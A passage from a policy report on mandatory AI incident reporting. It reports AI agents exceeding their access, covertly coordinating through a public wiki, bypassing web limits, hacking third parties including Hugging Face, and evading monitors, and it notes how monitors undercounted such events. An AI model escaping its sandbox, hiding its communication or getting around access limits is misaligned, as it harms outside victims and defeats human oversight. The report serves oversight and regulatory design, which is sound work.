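| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Disclosed on its own terms | The victim | About 10 days | None so far |
| OpenAI and the German wiki | Stayed silent | Outside researchers and Reuters | More than 10 weeks | None so far |
| Anthropic's visa applications | Told the government | Anthropic | About 5 months after the first | None so far |

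The table leaves out every firm whose silence worked, so it can't show how often firms get caught.

### Who exposed the gaps

A regulator can spot a blank answer or a suspicious date in a firm's filings, but it usually needs information from outside those filings to find an event the firm left out. GM's problem became clear because a plaintiff's lawyer hired an expert, and Honda's because NHTSA happened to have another list.

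Employees who knew about an incident seldom reported it in time. More than 100 Cruise employees knew that the taxi had dragged a pedestrian, and none appears to have told the DMV before another agency did. According to Nolan, OpenAI employees did speak up, but to Reuters, saying that they had known for weeks about the agents' activity on the wiki and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet.

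Outside researchers had found the same activity independently. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that on 2 June a moderator of the wiki noticed what looked like spam and began deleting it. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, and at one point began keeping backup copies because pages were disappearing in alphabetical order. The moderator had no way of recognising the activity as an AI incident, so a channel for victims' reports would have been of little use.

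In late September, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* that AI agents were getting around limits on their internet access by using a public service that scans websites for security threats. The agents had also tried three times to hack public data providers, including an Australian government site. Some of this activity went back to at least 6 March, two months before the earliest incident previously disclosed. Without needing anything from OpenAI, the researchers linked at least some of the activity to agents previously attributed to the company.

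### Concealment, poor systems and honest disagreement

The clearest proof of concealment came from what GM and Cruise admitted to prosecutors.

When a poor system causes errors, they tend to appear even where the firm had nothing to gain from them. Honda's files on pressure washers also had blank dates, and US government bodies were the least punctual at posting trial results.

A disagreement over meaning is most believable when the firm states its reading openly and a court agrees, as happened with X's objection to California's law. Honda conceded that its reading of "received" was wrong, which doesn't prove bad faith but makes the reading hard to defend as reasonable.

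Several cases began as honest mistakes and became more serious. Honda and Novo Nordisk both found faults in their own reporting procedures but did not fix them properly. Fixing them would have meant more work and more reports, so the faults could persist without anyone deciding to hide anything.

The available evidence doesn't always show why a firm reported late. A drug company that takes an extra month to verify a death looks the same from outside as one that is stalling. Tesla's explanation for its late reports may be true, but its answers to NHTSA are not public.

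OpenAI's silence about the wiki is similarly hard to judge. Nolan reports that the company denied its lawyers had pressured employees, which doesn't fully answer an accusation about executives. OpenAI also argued, correctly, that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, but it did not say when it had learned of the activity. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief burst in July, and Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down. If so, somebody there may have known more than ten weeks before the public did. But the run could also have ended on schedule, without anyone checking what the agents had done.

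### When silence pays

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) set out the basic economics of self-reporting in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. A regulator saves money when firms report themselves because it doesn't have to catch them. A firm that reports swaps an uncertain penalty for a certain one, so a firm that cares only about money will report only if doing so costs no more than it expects to pay if it stays silent.

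Let *C* be the cost of reporting, *q* the chance of discovery, *F* the fine for silence, and *L* the added loss if the truth comes out, such as lawsuits and lost customers. Silence pays when

*C* > *q*(*F* + *L*)

The simpler formula near the start left out *L* and assumed that discovery would cost the firm *C* plus the fine. But *C* and *L* can differ greatly, because customers who would forgive an incident may not forgive a cover-up.

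Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million, while staying silent would lead to a $1 million fine and $50 million in added losses if the incident were discovered. Silence would then cost less on average if the chance of discovery were below 20/51, or about 39%. The table shows how this changes with the fine. A negative figure means the developer would do better to report.

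| Fine | Silence pays below a discovery chance of | Gain from silence at 10% | At 30% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 39% | $14.9 million | $4.7 million | −$5.5 million |
| $10 million | 33% | $14 million | $2 million | −$10 million |
| $50 million | 20% | $10 million | −$10 million | −$30 million |
| $140 million | 11% | $1 million | −$37 million | −$75 million |
| $600 million | 3% | −$45 million | −$175 million | −$305 million |

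California's maximum fine is $1 million, and NHTSA's current maximum for a related series of violations is close to $140 million. Multiplying California's fine by ten would barely change the developer's decision about whether to report. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the fine has to reach $50 million to remove the financial incentive to stay silent, while at 40% a $1 million fine is just enough.

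The $50 million loss is the least reliable number in the example. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2011) studied how firms' share prices moved when British financial regulators announced penalties. The firms lost almost nine times as much in market value as they paid in fines, but only when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors. When it had hurt third parties, share prices rose slightly or did not change.

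An AI agent that escapes from a test mostly harms third parties. If the firm loses nothing beyond the fine, a $1 million fine gives it no financial reason to file a report that would cost it $20 million, even if discovery is certain. Under the study's nine-to-one ratio, a fine for harming third parties would need to be about ten times as large to cost a firm as much as a fine for harming customers. In a VoxEU article, the researchers also concluded that penalties should be much larger for harming third parties.

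The comparison with finance may be too pessimistic. A bank that rigs an interest rate can still serve its own customers well, but an agent that breaks into a stranger's servers might also break into a customer's. An AI developer therefore probably suffers some added loss, but nobody has measured it.

The model also treats the chance of discovery as fixed, but a firm can lower it by investigating less. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes firms burying forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and points to signs of this in cyber insurance. Managers' interests also differ from the firm's, because those who choose silence may have left by the time anyone finds out. The model doesn't fit partial reports well, though firms often find them more tempting than silence. It also doesn't apply to firms that haven't noticed an incident, because they aren't deciding whether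 to report one.

Even some voluntary disclosures fit the model. Once Hugging Face had announced the break-in, disclosure was probably the less damaging choice for OpenAI as well as the right one. Anthropic's search of its old logs is better evidence of good intentions, because no victim had come forward.

### What research on deterrence suggests

Fining one firm can influence others. In a study of industrial water pollution, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that a single fine on one plant greatly increased the regulator's credibility with all the others. This suggests the FDA has given up a good deal of influence over other firms by never fining anyone over missing trial results. Frontier developers are few and follow each other's legal troubles closely, so one fine might well affect them all.

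Some evidence also supports leniency toward firms that report their own violations. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators shifted enforcement away from such firms, and that those that also committed to policing themselves later complied better. But these firms had volunteered, and firms that were already improving may be more willing to come forward. Rewarding every disclosure may also encourage firms to report small violations and hide large ones.

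Clear rules seem to work better than ones that depend on managers' judgment. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) studied companies that had suffered cyberattacks and found that managers were less likely to trade on the news before releasing it if state law clearly required disclosure. Managers were inclined to trade on attacks they had withheld when the threshold was more discretionary. SB 53's "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the same kind of discretionary threshold, though the study concerns share trading and doesn't measure how many incidents firms report.

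Making reports mandatory does not ensure that people file them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions. It suggests that reporting systems may work better when those who report share an interest in the results or have a safe harbour, which limits how others can use a report against them.

These findings may not apply well to AI, because nobody outside a developer can observe its internal tests unless an agent escapes the test environment. A pollution inspector, by comparison, can test the water downstream of a factory without the owner's help.

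### How frontier AI differs

SB 53 covers only about five developers, so officials have few rivals to compare and can't use the statistical methods that work on hundreds of thousands of drug reports. Each developer may also fear that even an anonymous summary will identify it. One advantage of the small number is that a modest team of officials could get to know every firm.

Many incidents happen while a company is using a model internally, where no doctors, drivers or customers can complain. Public posts can't replace those complaints. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected users' accounts of AI misbehaviour from X, concludes that nobody can determine its true rate without developers' internal monitoring data.

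AI developers may not know about all of their own incidents either. *Deviant Machines* (2026), an analysis of the year's incidents using criminologists' methods, lists several known undercounts. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two reported cases. Anthropic's first scan of its test transcripts missed one of the four incidents it eventually found. OpenAI has said that reviewing petabytes of agents' logs will take months, and it has been notifying dozens of third parties. An AI developer's claim not to have known about an incident is therefore more plausible than the same claim from a carmaker with crash reports on file, and harder to disprove.

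AI developers also replace their products much faster than carmakers do. A Chevrolet Cobalt with a bad switch stayed on the road for years, so even a late report could save lives. By the time the public learned of the wiki, OpenAI was introducing a new model, Astra. Nolan reports that the company's tests had found that Astra's written reasoning revealed much less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's. A report that arrives several months late may describe a model the developer has retired, and the monitoring methods that would have caught the problem may no longer work on its successor.

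There is also no settled definition of an AI incident. Wei and Heim looked for a consensus definition in July 2025 and found none. The European Commission has confirmed that OpenAI sent it an incident report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when the report arrived. A Commission spokesperson told the news outlet Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident from the same summer, a hack of the software package host RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the AI Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI may have had a sound reason for treating the wiki and RubyGems differently, but it would be hard to prove any reason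 unsound under such a loose definition.

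## Designs for reliable incident data from AI developers

A developer can defend almost any reading of a loose definition, so better data have to start with a clearer account of what firms must report. GovAI's September 2026 brief recommends that lawmakers:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- cover incidents during training, testing and internal use
- require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses
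- make it easier to trace an action to the AI agent that took it
- specify what data developers must preserve
- try out safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports
- make developers plan and carry out fixes, and share the lessons across the industry.

Developers would prefer a narrower reporting duty. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* calls for precise definitions tied to concrete thresholds or kinds of harm, and would leave near misses to voluntary sharing.

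*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, focuses on how California should implement SB 53. It describes the law as relying on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the companies' claims. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on news stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

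### What developers should report

The forum is right that reporting triggers should be precise, but a precise trigger doesn't have to depend on harm. A law could require a report whenever an AI agent, without instructions:

- enters a computer system outside its task
- uses a password or other credential that nobody gave it
- contacts an outside person or organisation
- alters or deletes logs, or evades a monitor
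- copies a model's weights
- gets around a technical limit on its access.

Engineers can check each of these in the logs without having to estimate catastrophic risk, much as a carmaker can check whether an airbag deployed.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour that make a good test of reporting triggers: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on the model's own web tool. Anthropic judged that all four had minimal real-world impact, so the list above would cover them but a trigger based on serious harm would not.

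The main drawback, as the link shorteners also show, is that agents may get around minor limits thousands of times a week, and a report on each would bury the serious cases. Developers could instead file one report for each pattern of behaviour and update the number of occurrences monthly. A harm trigger is still necessary alongside the list, because an agent can hurt someone while following its instructions exactly.

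Near misses provide many more cases to learn from than harmful incidents do. In a hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and less than 1% caused major harm. Wei and Heim also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. The ratio for AI could be very different, but with only about five frontier developers, a regulator that waits for serious harm will have few cases to study.

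The Frontier Model Forum argues that broad triggers for mandatory reporting could discourage companies from sharing early warnings voluntarily. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says the agreement's first year led to concrete safety improvements but gives no examples, and the Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that details of how companies used the agreement were unclear.

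The Hugging Face case suggests voluntary sharing isn't enough. OpenAI's staff saw the first signs in late May, yet Anthropic, a fellow member, searched its own logs only after the public disclosure in July. Either OpenAI didn't share what it had seen, or sharing it had little effect. OpenAI may not have realised in May that the behaviour mattered to anyone else, which is a good reason not to let companies decide what matters enough to report.

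Reporting rules also need to cover models before release. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes a mandatory system, modelled partly on those in nuclear power and aviation, that covers only incidents after deployment. That system would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Developers can reasonably object that safety testers are supposed to provoke bad behaviour, and that a duty to report it would discourage tough tests. A rule could exempt behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, as long as it stays inside the test environment. For example, a developer would not have to report that a model deceived a simulated manager when a tester prompted it to, but would have to report the incident if the model emailed a real manager at another company.

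Even this wider rule would leave a large gap, because nobody holds central logs for freely available AI models. Matias and Zhang point to a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that a computer worm could run on such models and adapt as it spread. The main evidence of such attacks will have to come from victims and security researchers.

### A clock that starts at first suspicion

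OpenAI had another warning between the internet access in late May and the outage in early July. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that an automated security flag led a second OpenAI team to evidence of the agents' activity on 27 June. If developers had to send a brief notice within 72 hours of first suspecting an incident, OpenAI's notices would have been due by early June, 30 June and about 8 July, all before the agents broke into Hugging Face on 10–12 July.

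The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines too short for proper analysis produce unreliable reports. This is a good argument against requiring an explanation within 72 hours, but not against requiring a notice. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security problem and later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies. The early notice should therefore cover what happened and whether it has stopped, and leave the cause to a later report.

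Requiring a notice for every alert would overwhelm a small state office with false alarms. For example, a developer's monitors might raise 1,000 alerts a month, of which only ten are real. A better rule would give the developer 72 hours either to dismiss an alert, with a reason recorded in its logs, or to notify the regulator. The office would then receive the ten real cases and a few unresolved ones, and auditors could check a sample of the dismissals.

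Under this rule, a developer that left an alert unopened would miss the reporting deadline. In the earlier March 2027 example, the notice would be due on 7 March, two days before an engineer reads the logs. Developers might respond by making their monitors less sensitive, so the rule would also have to require working monitors on high-risk tests. NIST, NSA and CISA already recommend that companies validate their monitors.

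### Logs and independent investigators

Without logs, it is hard to prove that a report was late or false. OpenAI's engineers erased the agents' messages by accident. A rule could prevent such losses by requiring developers to keep an unalterable copy of test logs on a separate system. It should also require them to keep the model after a serious incident, so that investigators can rerun the events.

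Developers can object that agents produce enormous logs and that storing conversations threatens users' privacy. The privacy objection is strong for public chatbots but much weaker for internal tests, which mostly involve no users. A law could require developers to keep complete logs of high-risk tests for, say, two years, but only the records around an alert for public products.

GovAI's recommendation on tracing agents would help people like the moderator of the German wiki. If agents' web requests carried an identifier, a victim could ask the developer what had happened. An agent trying to avoid detection might remove the identifier, so developers would also need their own record of outgoing traffic. The federal agencies recommend routing any necessary network access through a monitored gateway, which could produce that record.

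Someone outside the company then has to review this data. OpenAI chose the people who investigated the Hugging Face incident and the period they could examine. Jackson and Ford report that the three investigators had no access to the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents, and received a much fuller dataset only near the end of their six days. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the fuller dataset greatly changed their understanding of what the agents were trying to do. Another, Ajeya Cotra, argued that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to invite investigators voluntarily.

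The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, offers a model for investigating AI incidents. According to Wei and Heim, companies cooperate with it more readily because it has no regulatory power and because taking part gives them access to information about the accident. An AI equivalent would need the power to demand logs and to choose its own questions.

The main difficulty for an agency investigating AI incidents would be speed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on two 2024 Ford crashes appeared in 2026, and an AI developer could replace a model several times in that period. The agency should therefore publish the basic facts of an incident within about 30 days and take longer to establish the causes. It would also struggle to hire people who understand frontier models and don't work for a frontier developer, though a handful of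 well-paid specialists could probably handle the few most serious cases each year.

### Estimating the missing reports

A regulator can estimate the total number of incidents, including those missing from both lists, by comparing a firm's list with a second one compiled independently. Suppose a firm reports 40 events in a year, security researchers and victims independently find 30, and 20 events appear on both lists. The firm reported two-thirds of the events that the others found, so if it reported the same share of all events, the total is about 60.

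The firm reported 20 of the 30 events that outsiders found, or two-thirds. If it reported the same share of all events, its 40 reports are two-thirds of the total:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together, the two lists contain 50 different events, so the estimate implies that about ten are missing from both. Allowing only for chance, the true total could be anywhere from about 50 to 70.

This calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an event's presence on one list doesn't change its chance of appearing on the other. AI incidents will often violate this assumption, because conspicuous break-ins tend to appear on both lists and quiet ones on neither. In the example below, the counts are the same 40, 30 and 20, but the firm has had 175 incidents.

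| | True number | Firm reports | Outsiders find | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous incidents | 25 | 20 | 24 | 19 |
| Quiet incidents | 150 | 20 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 175 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

The simple estimate is still 60, so the regulator would think the firm had reported 67% of its incidents when it had reported only 23%. Estimating each group separately gives about 25 conspicuous incidents and 120 quiet ones. The total of 145 is much closer to the truth, but the estimate for quiet incidents depends on a single match.

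The estimate can also be too high. If a firm leaves out events because victims have already publicised them, the lists will overlap too little. Poor matching has the same effect. If the regulator fails to match ten of the 20 shared events, the estimate doubles to 120. Better tracing of agents would reduce this error.

A second account can help even when it isn't independent. In October 2026, AI agents attacked the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, after the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave them an impossible task. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, recounts that both organisations published their accounts on the same day. Comparing the two accounts is a good check on their accuracy. But each organisation knew that the other would publish, so cases like this would overstate how complete companies' reporting is.

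Outsiders will never see an incident that stays inside a developer's network, so nobody can estimate how many of these a firm has missed by comparing its list with an independent one. Auditors could read a random sample of logs, but serious incidents are too rare to find reliably this way. A random sample of 1,000 of Anthropic's test logs would have had about a 3% chance of including any of its four known incidents.

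Staged incidents would probably work better. An auditor could secretly stage 50 harmless violations in a developer's tests and count how many the developer reports. If it reports 35, it probably reports around 70% of incidents of that kind, with a margin of error from 56% to 81%. Real incidents may be subtler than staged ones, so this estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. The regulator would also have to remove the staged cases from its data.

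### What aviation's safe harbour protects

A thorough incident report describes what failed and what engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Aviation addresses this problem through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which pilots and other aviation workers report mistakes and hazards to NASA. NASA removes their names before sharing the reports, and with certain exceptions, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot use the reports to punish anyone.

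The FAA can still pursue a pilot who reports a violation if it learns of the violation from another source, such as radar. But its policy is to waive the fine or licence suspension if the pilot sent NASA the report within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. The waiver excludes deliberate violations, crimes, accidents and cases that show a pilot isn't competent to fly. NASA passes reports of crimes or accidents to the authorities without anonymising them.

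Wei and Heim call the aviation reporting system the gold standard for voluntary reporting. It has received more than two million reports since 1975, and these have revealed hazards that no other source had. NASA's independence from the regulator helped it win pilots' trust, and the FAA involved the industry early in the design. But only 23 of about 800 companies joined a system for American railways that was modeled on it, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

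AI developers are more like the railways than like pilots. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among many thousands, but readers could easily guess which of five developers had trained a particular model. Developers also compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in AI.

A safe harbour like aviation's would do little to encourage AI developers to report incidents, because it protects against the regulator's penalties rather than lawsuits. A pilot's main fear is losing a licence, which the FAA can promise not to take. California's fine is at most $1 million, so waiving it would be worth little to a developer that fears lawsuits from victims and shareholders. Keeping incident reports out of court might work better. In a survey of doctors cited by Wei and Heim, 72% said they would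 be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports.

Legislators could therefore stop plaintiffs from using a developer's report in court while leaving the underlying facts available. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, it could still obtain logs and question engineers, but it couldn't show the jury a sentence from OpenAI's report admitting that a monitor should have caught the agents. Victims would lose some convenient evidence, but developers wouldn't make many of those admissions without the protection.

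The protection should have limits, as aviation's does. It should cover only prompt and honest reports, and exclude deliberate violations and serious harm. OpenAI's early warnings in May and June would have qualified, because nobody had intended the agents' behaviour and no victim was yet known. The Hugging Face break-in probably wouldn't have, but that seems the right balance, because developers can easily keep early warnings quiet, while a break-in often has a victim who will notice.

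A state safe harbour could protect developers only partly. Federal courts hearing claims under federal law don't have to follow a state's rules on protected evidence, and a promise from California wouldn't bind European regulators. A federal safe harbour would protect developers more.

GovAI's suggestion of a pilot scheme is sensible because evidence from AI is lacking. The pilot could start with near misses. According to Wei and Heim, experts agree that companies should be able to report these without punishment. Staging incidents before and after this protection began could show whether developers reported a larger share of them afterwards. If they didn't, legislators should end the protection.

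The aviation scheme may suit individual engineers better than their employers. An engineer worried about a test could write to a body outside the regulator. That body would remove the engineer's name and look for similar reports from other companies. Readers could easily guess who wrote some reports from small teams, but an engineer would still be much harder to identify than a company.

### Protected insiders and penalties

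California protects some employees from retaliation when they report dangers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the outside organisations that evaluate models have no such protection, even when they take part in a government investigation. A developer could stop hiring an evaluator that reported it. The law's threshold for catastrophic risk is high, so it may also not cover an engineer who sees a smaller incident go unreported.

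A better law would protect employees, contractors and evaluators who speak up when they reasonably believe that a developer has failed to report something it should have. Companies will worry about disgruntled staff and leaked secrets. Protecting only disclosures to a regulator would address most of that concern, though the regulator would have to respond quickly enough that employees don't feel they must go to the press.

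Penalties for late reports should grow each day with no cap, unlike NHTSA's fines. False reports should carry a separate penalty, whether or not the falsehood concerned catastrophic risk. Both penalties should be large enough to outweigh what a firm gains by staying silent, given a realistic chance of discovery.

Heavy fines for late reports could discourage companies from searching their old logs, as Tesla's case shows. Regulators could waive most of the fine when a company finds a missing incident itself and reports it within days. They should charge the full fine if the company had already received a complaint or an inquiry about the incident.

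*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests a kind of bond for voluntary reporting schemes. Developers would pay upfront and gradually get the money back if they took part in good faith, so the scheme's operator wouldn't have to collect a fine from an unwilling company. People would still argue about what counts as good faith, so the operator should use measurable tests, such as the share of staged incidents a developer reports.

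### What regulators and the public should see

Other developers need to learn about an incident quickly, but they don't necessarily need to know who was responsible. A regulator could publish each new pattern of behaviour within a month, along with the kind of task, the control that failed and the fix. In its October report, Anthropic described the four patterns in useful detail without naming the affected organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. OpenAI has also published updates on harm to outsiders, but a company can stop voluntary updates at any time.

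The regulator could combine several months of reports on minor incidents to make developers harder to identify. When an agent harms an outsider, however, the public has a stronger claim to know which company was responsible, and the victim may name it anyway. Alongside incident counts, the regulator should also publish the number of agent runs and how closely the developer monitored them, so that readers can allow for detection bias.

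Incident reports could also help attackers, since a database of methods that agents have used to escape would attract hackers and perhaps misbehaving agents. The regulator could keep only general descriptions and require the developer to preserve any working attack code. California's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, already restricts reports on internal use to staff who need them. A form with fixed public fields would leave companies less room to cite trade secrets in broad confidentiality claims than NHTSA's open-ended narrative does. Questions limited to past events would also be easier to defend under the First Amendment.

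Cal OES will need a way to decide which reports to read first. The Carnegie report says this choice will shape how California manages risks for years. Staff could start with ongoing incidents, then those affecting outsiders, then those in which an agent evaded oversight. Repeats of a known pattern could wait, unless they suddenly became more common.

The Frontier Model Forum is right that a duty to report doesn't create the capacity to respond. An office of 30 people at $250,000 each would cost $7.5 million a year, or $1.5 million per developer if five developers split the cost. Developers also need a way to avoid filing the same facts many times. Wei and Heim count at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies. The US Coast Guard runs a single contact point that passes reports of spills and rail accidents to the right agencies, and a similar one could handle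 AI incidents.

### Three complete designs

The narrow duty described here follows the Frontier Model Forum's preferences and uses California's thresholds. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, but only if it crosses a high threshold of harm or risk. Sharing near misses is voluntary.

The two-tier duty has a broad confidential part and a narrow public part. Developers send a confidential notice within 72 hours of suspecting any act on the list above, including near misses and events in internal tests. The limited safe harbour covers prompt notices. If an agent enters an outsider's system or harms someone, the developer must also tell the victim and the regulator within 72 hours of connecting the incident to its agent, and publish the basic facts within 30 days. Developers preserve their logs, face staged incidents every year and accept independent investigations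 of serious cases. Before restarting a test after an incident, they must explain how they fixed the problem.

Under standing inspection, developers preserve the same logs but file few reports. Government inspectors work inside each company, as they do at American nuclear plants, and can read any log or question any employee.

| Event in 2026 | Narrow duty | Two-tier duty | Standing inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
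| Late May: staff notice agents reaching the internet | Nothing due | Confidential notice by early June | Inspectors may notice, if they look at that test |
| 27 June: a second team finds the agents' activity | Nothing due | Another notice by 30 June | Inspectors could connect it with the events in May |
| 4–8 July: an outage, an investigation and a restart | Nothing due | Notice by about 8 July; OpenAI must explain its fix before restarting | Inspectors could question the restart |
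| 10–12 July: break-in at Hugging Face | Nothing due, by California's reading | Victim and regulator must hear by about 23 July | Inspectors learn when OpenAI does, or earlier |
| After the break-in | OpenAI decides who investigates and what they see | Independent investigators examine events from May onward | Inspectors already have the logs |
| What the public learns | Whatever OpenAI and Hugging Face disclose | Basic facts by about 19 August, causes later | Depends on what inspectors may publish |

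Under the two-tier duty, OpenAI would have needed an internal list of open notices, including a short one from June about the message board. The official who received that notice might well have done nothing, but the leaders of OpenAI's July investigation might have learned about the message board from the list before the tests restarted. The duty to explain the fix might have helped even more, since OpenAI had closed one known security hole without understanding what the agents were doing. The two-tier duty would not have made the July disclosure faster, because OpenAI disclosed its role one day after making the connection.

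Standing inspection would have offered the best chance of catching the problem, but it depends on finding skilled inspectors who don't become too friendly with the companies. Ten inspectors, two at each developer, could not follow tens of thousands of agents without AI tools, and those tools might come from the company under inspection. Placing inspectors at the companies would also give more government employees access to valuable secrets.

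The two-tier duty is the better place to start. If each developer filed 500 reports a year, the regulator would receive 2,500 in total, compared with the roughly 9,100 that NHTSA expects under its crash order. At NHTSA's estimate of about $250 a report, each developer would spend $125,000 a year on the forms. Even at 20 times that estimate, the forms would cost each developer only $2.5 million a year, although monitoring and storing logs would cost more. Legislators could reserve inspectors for developers that report too few of their staged incidents, perhaps fewer than 80% two years in a row, and make those developers pay for the inspectors.
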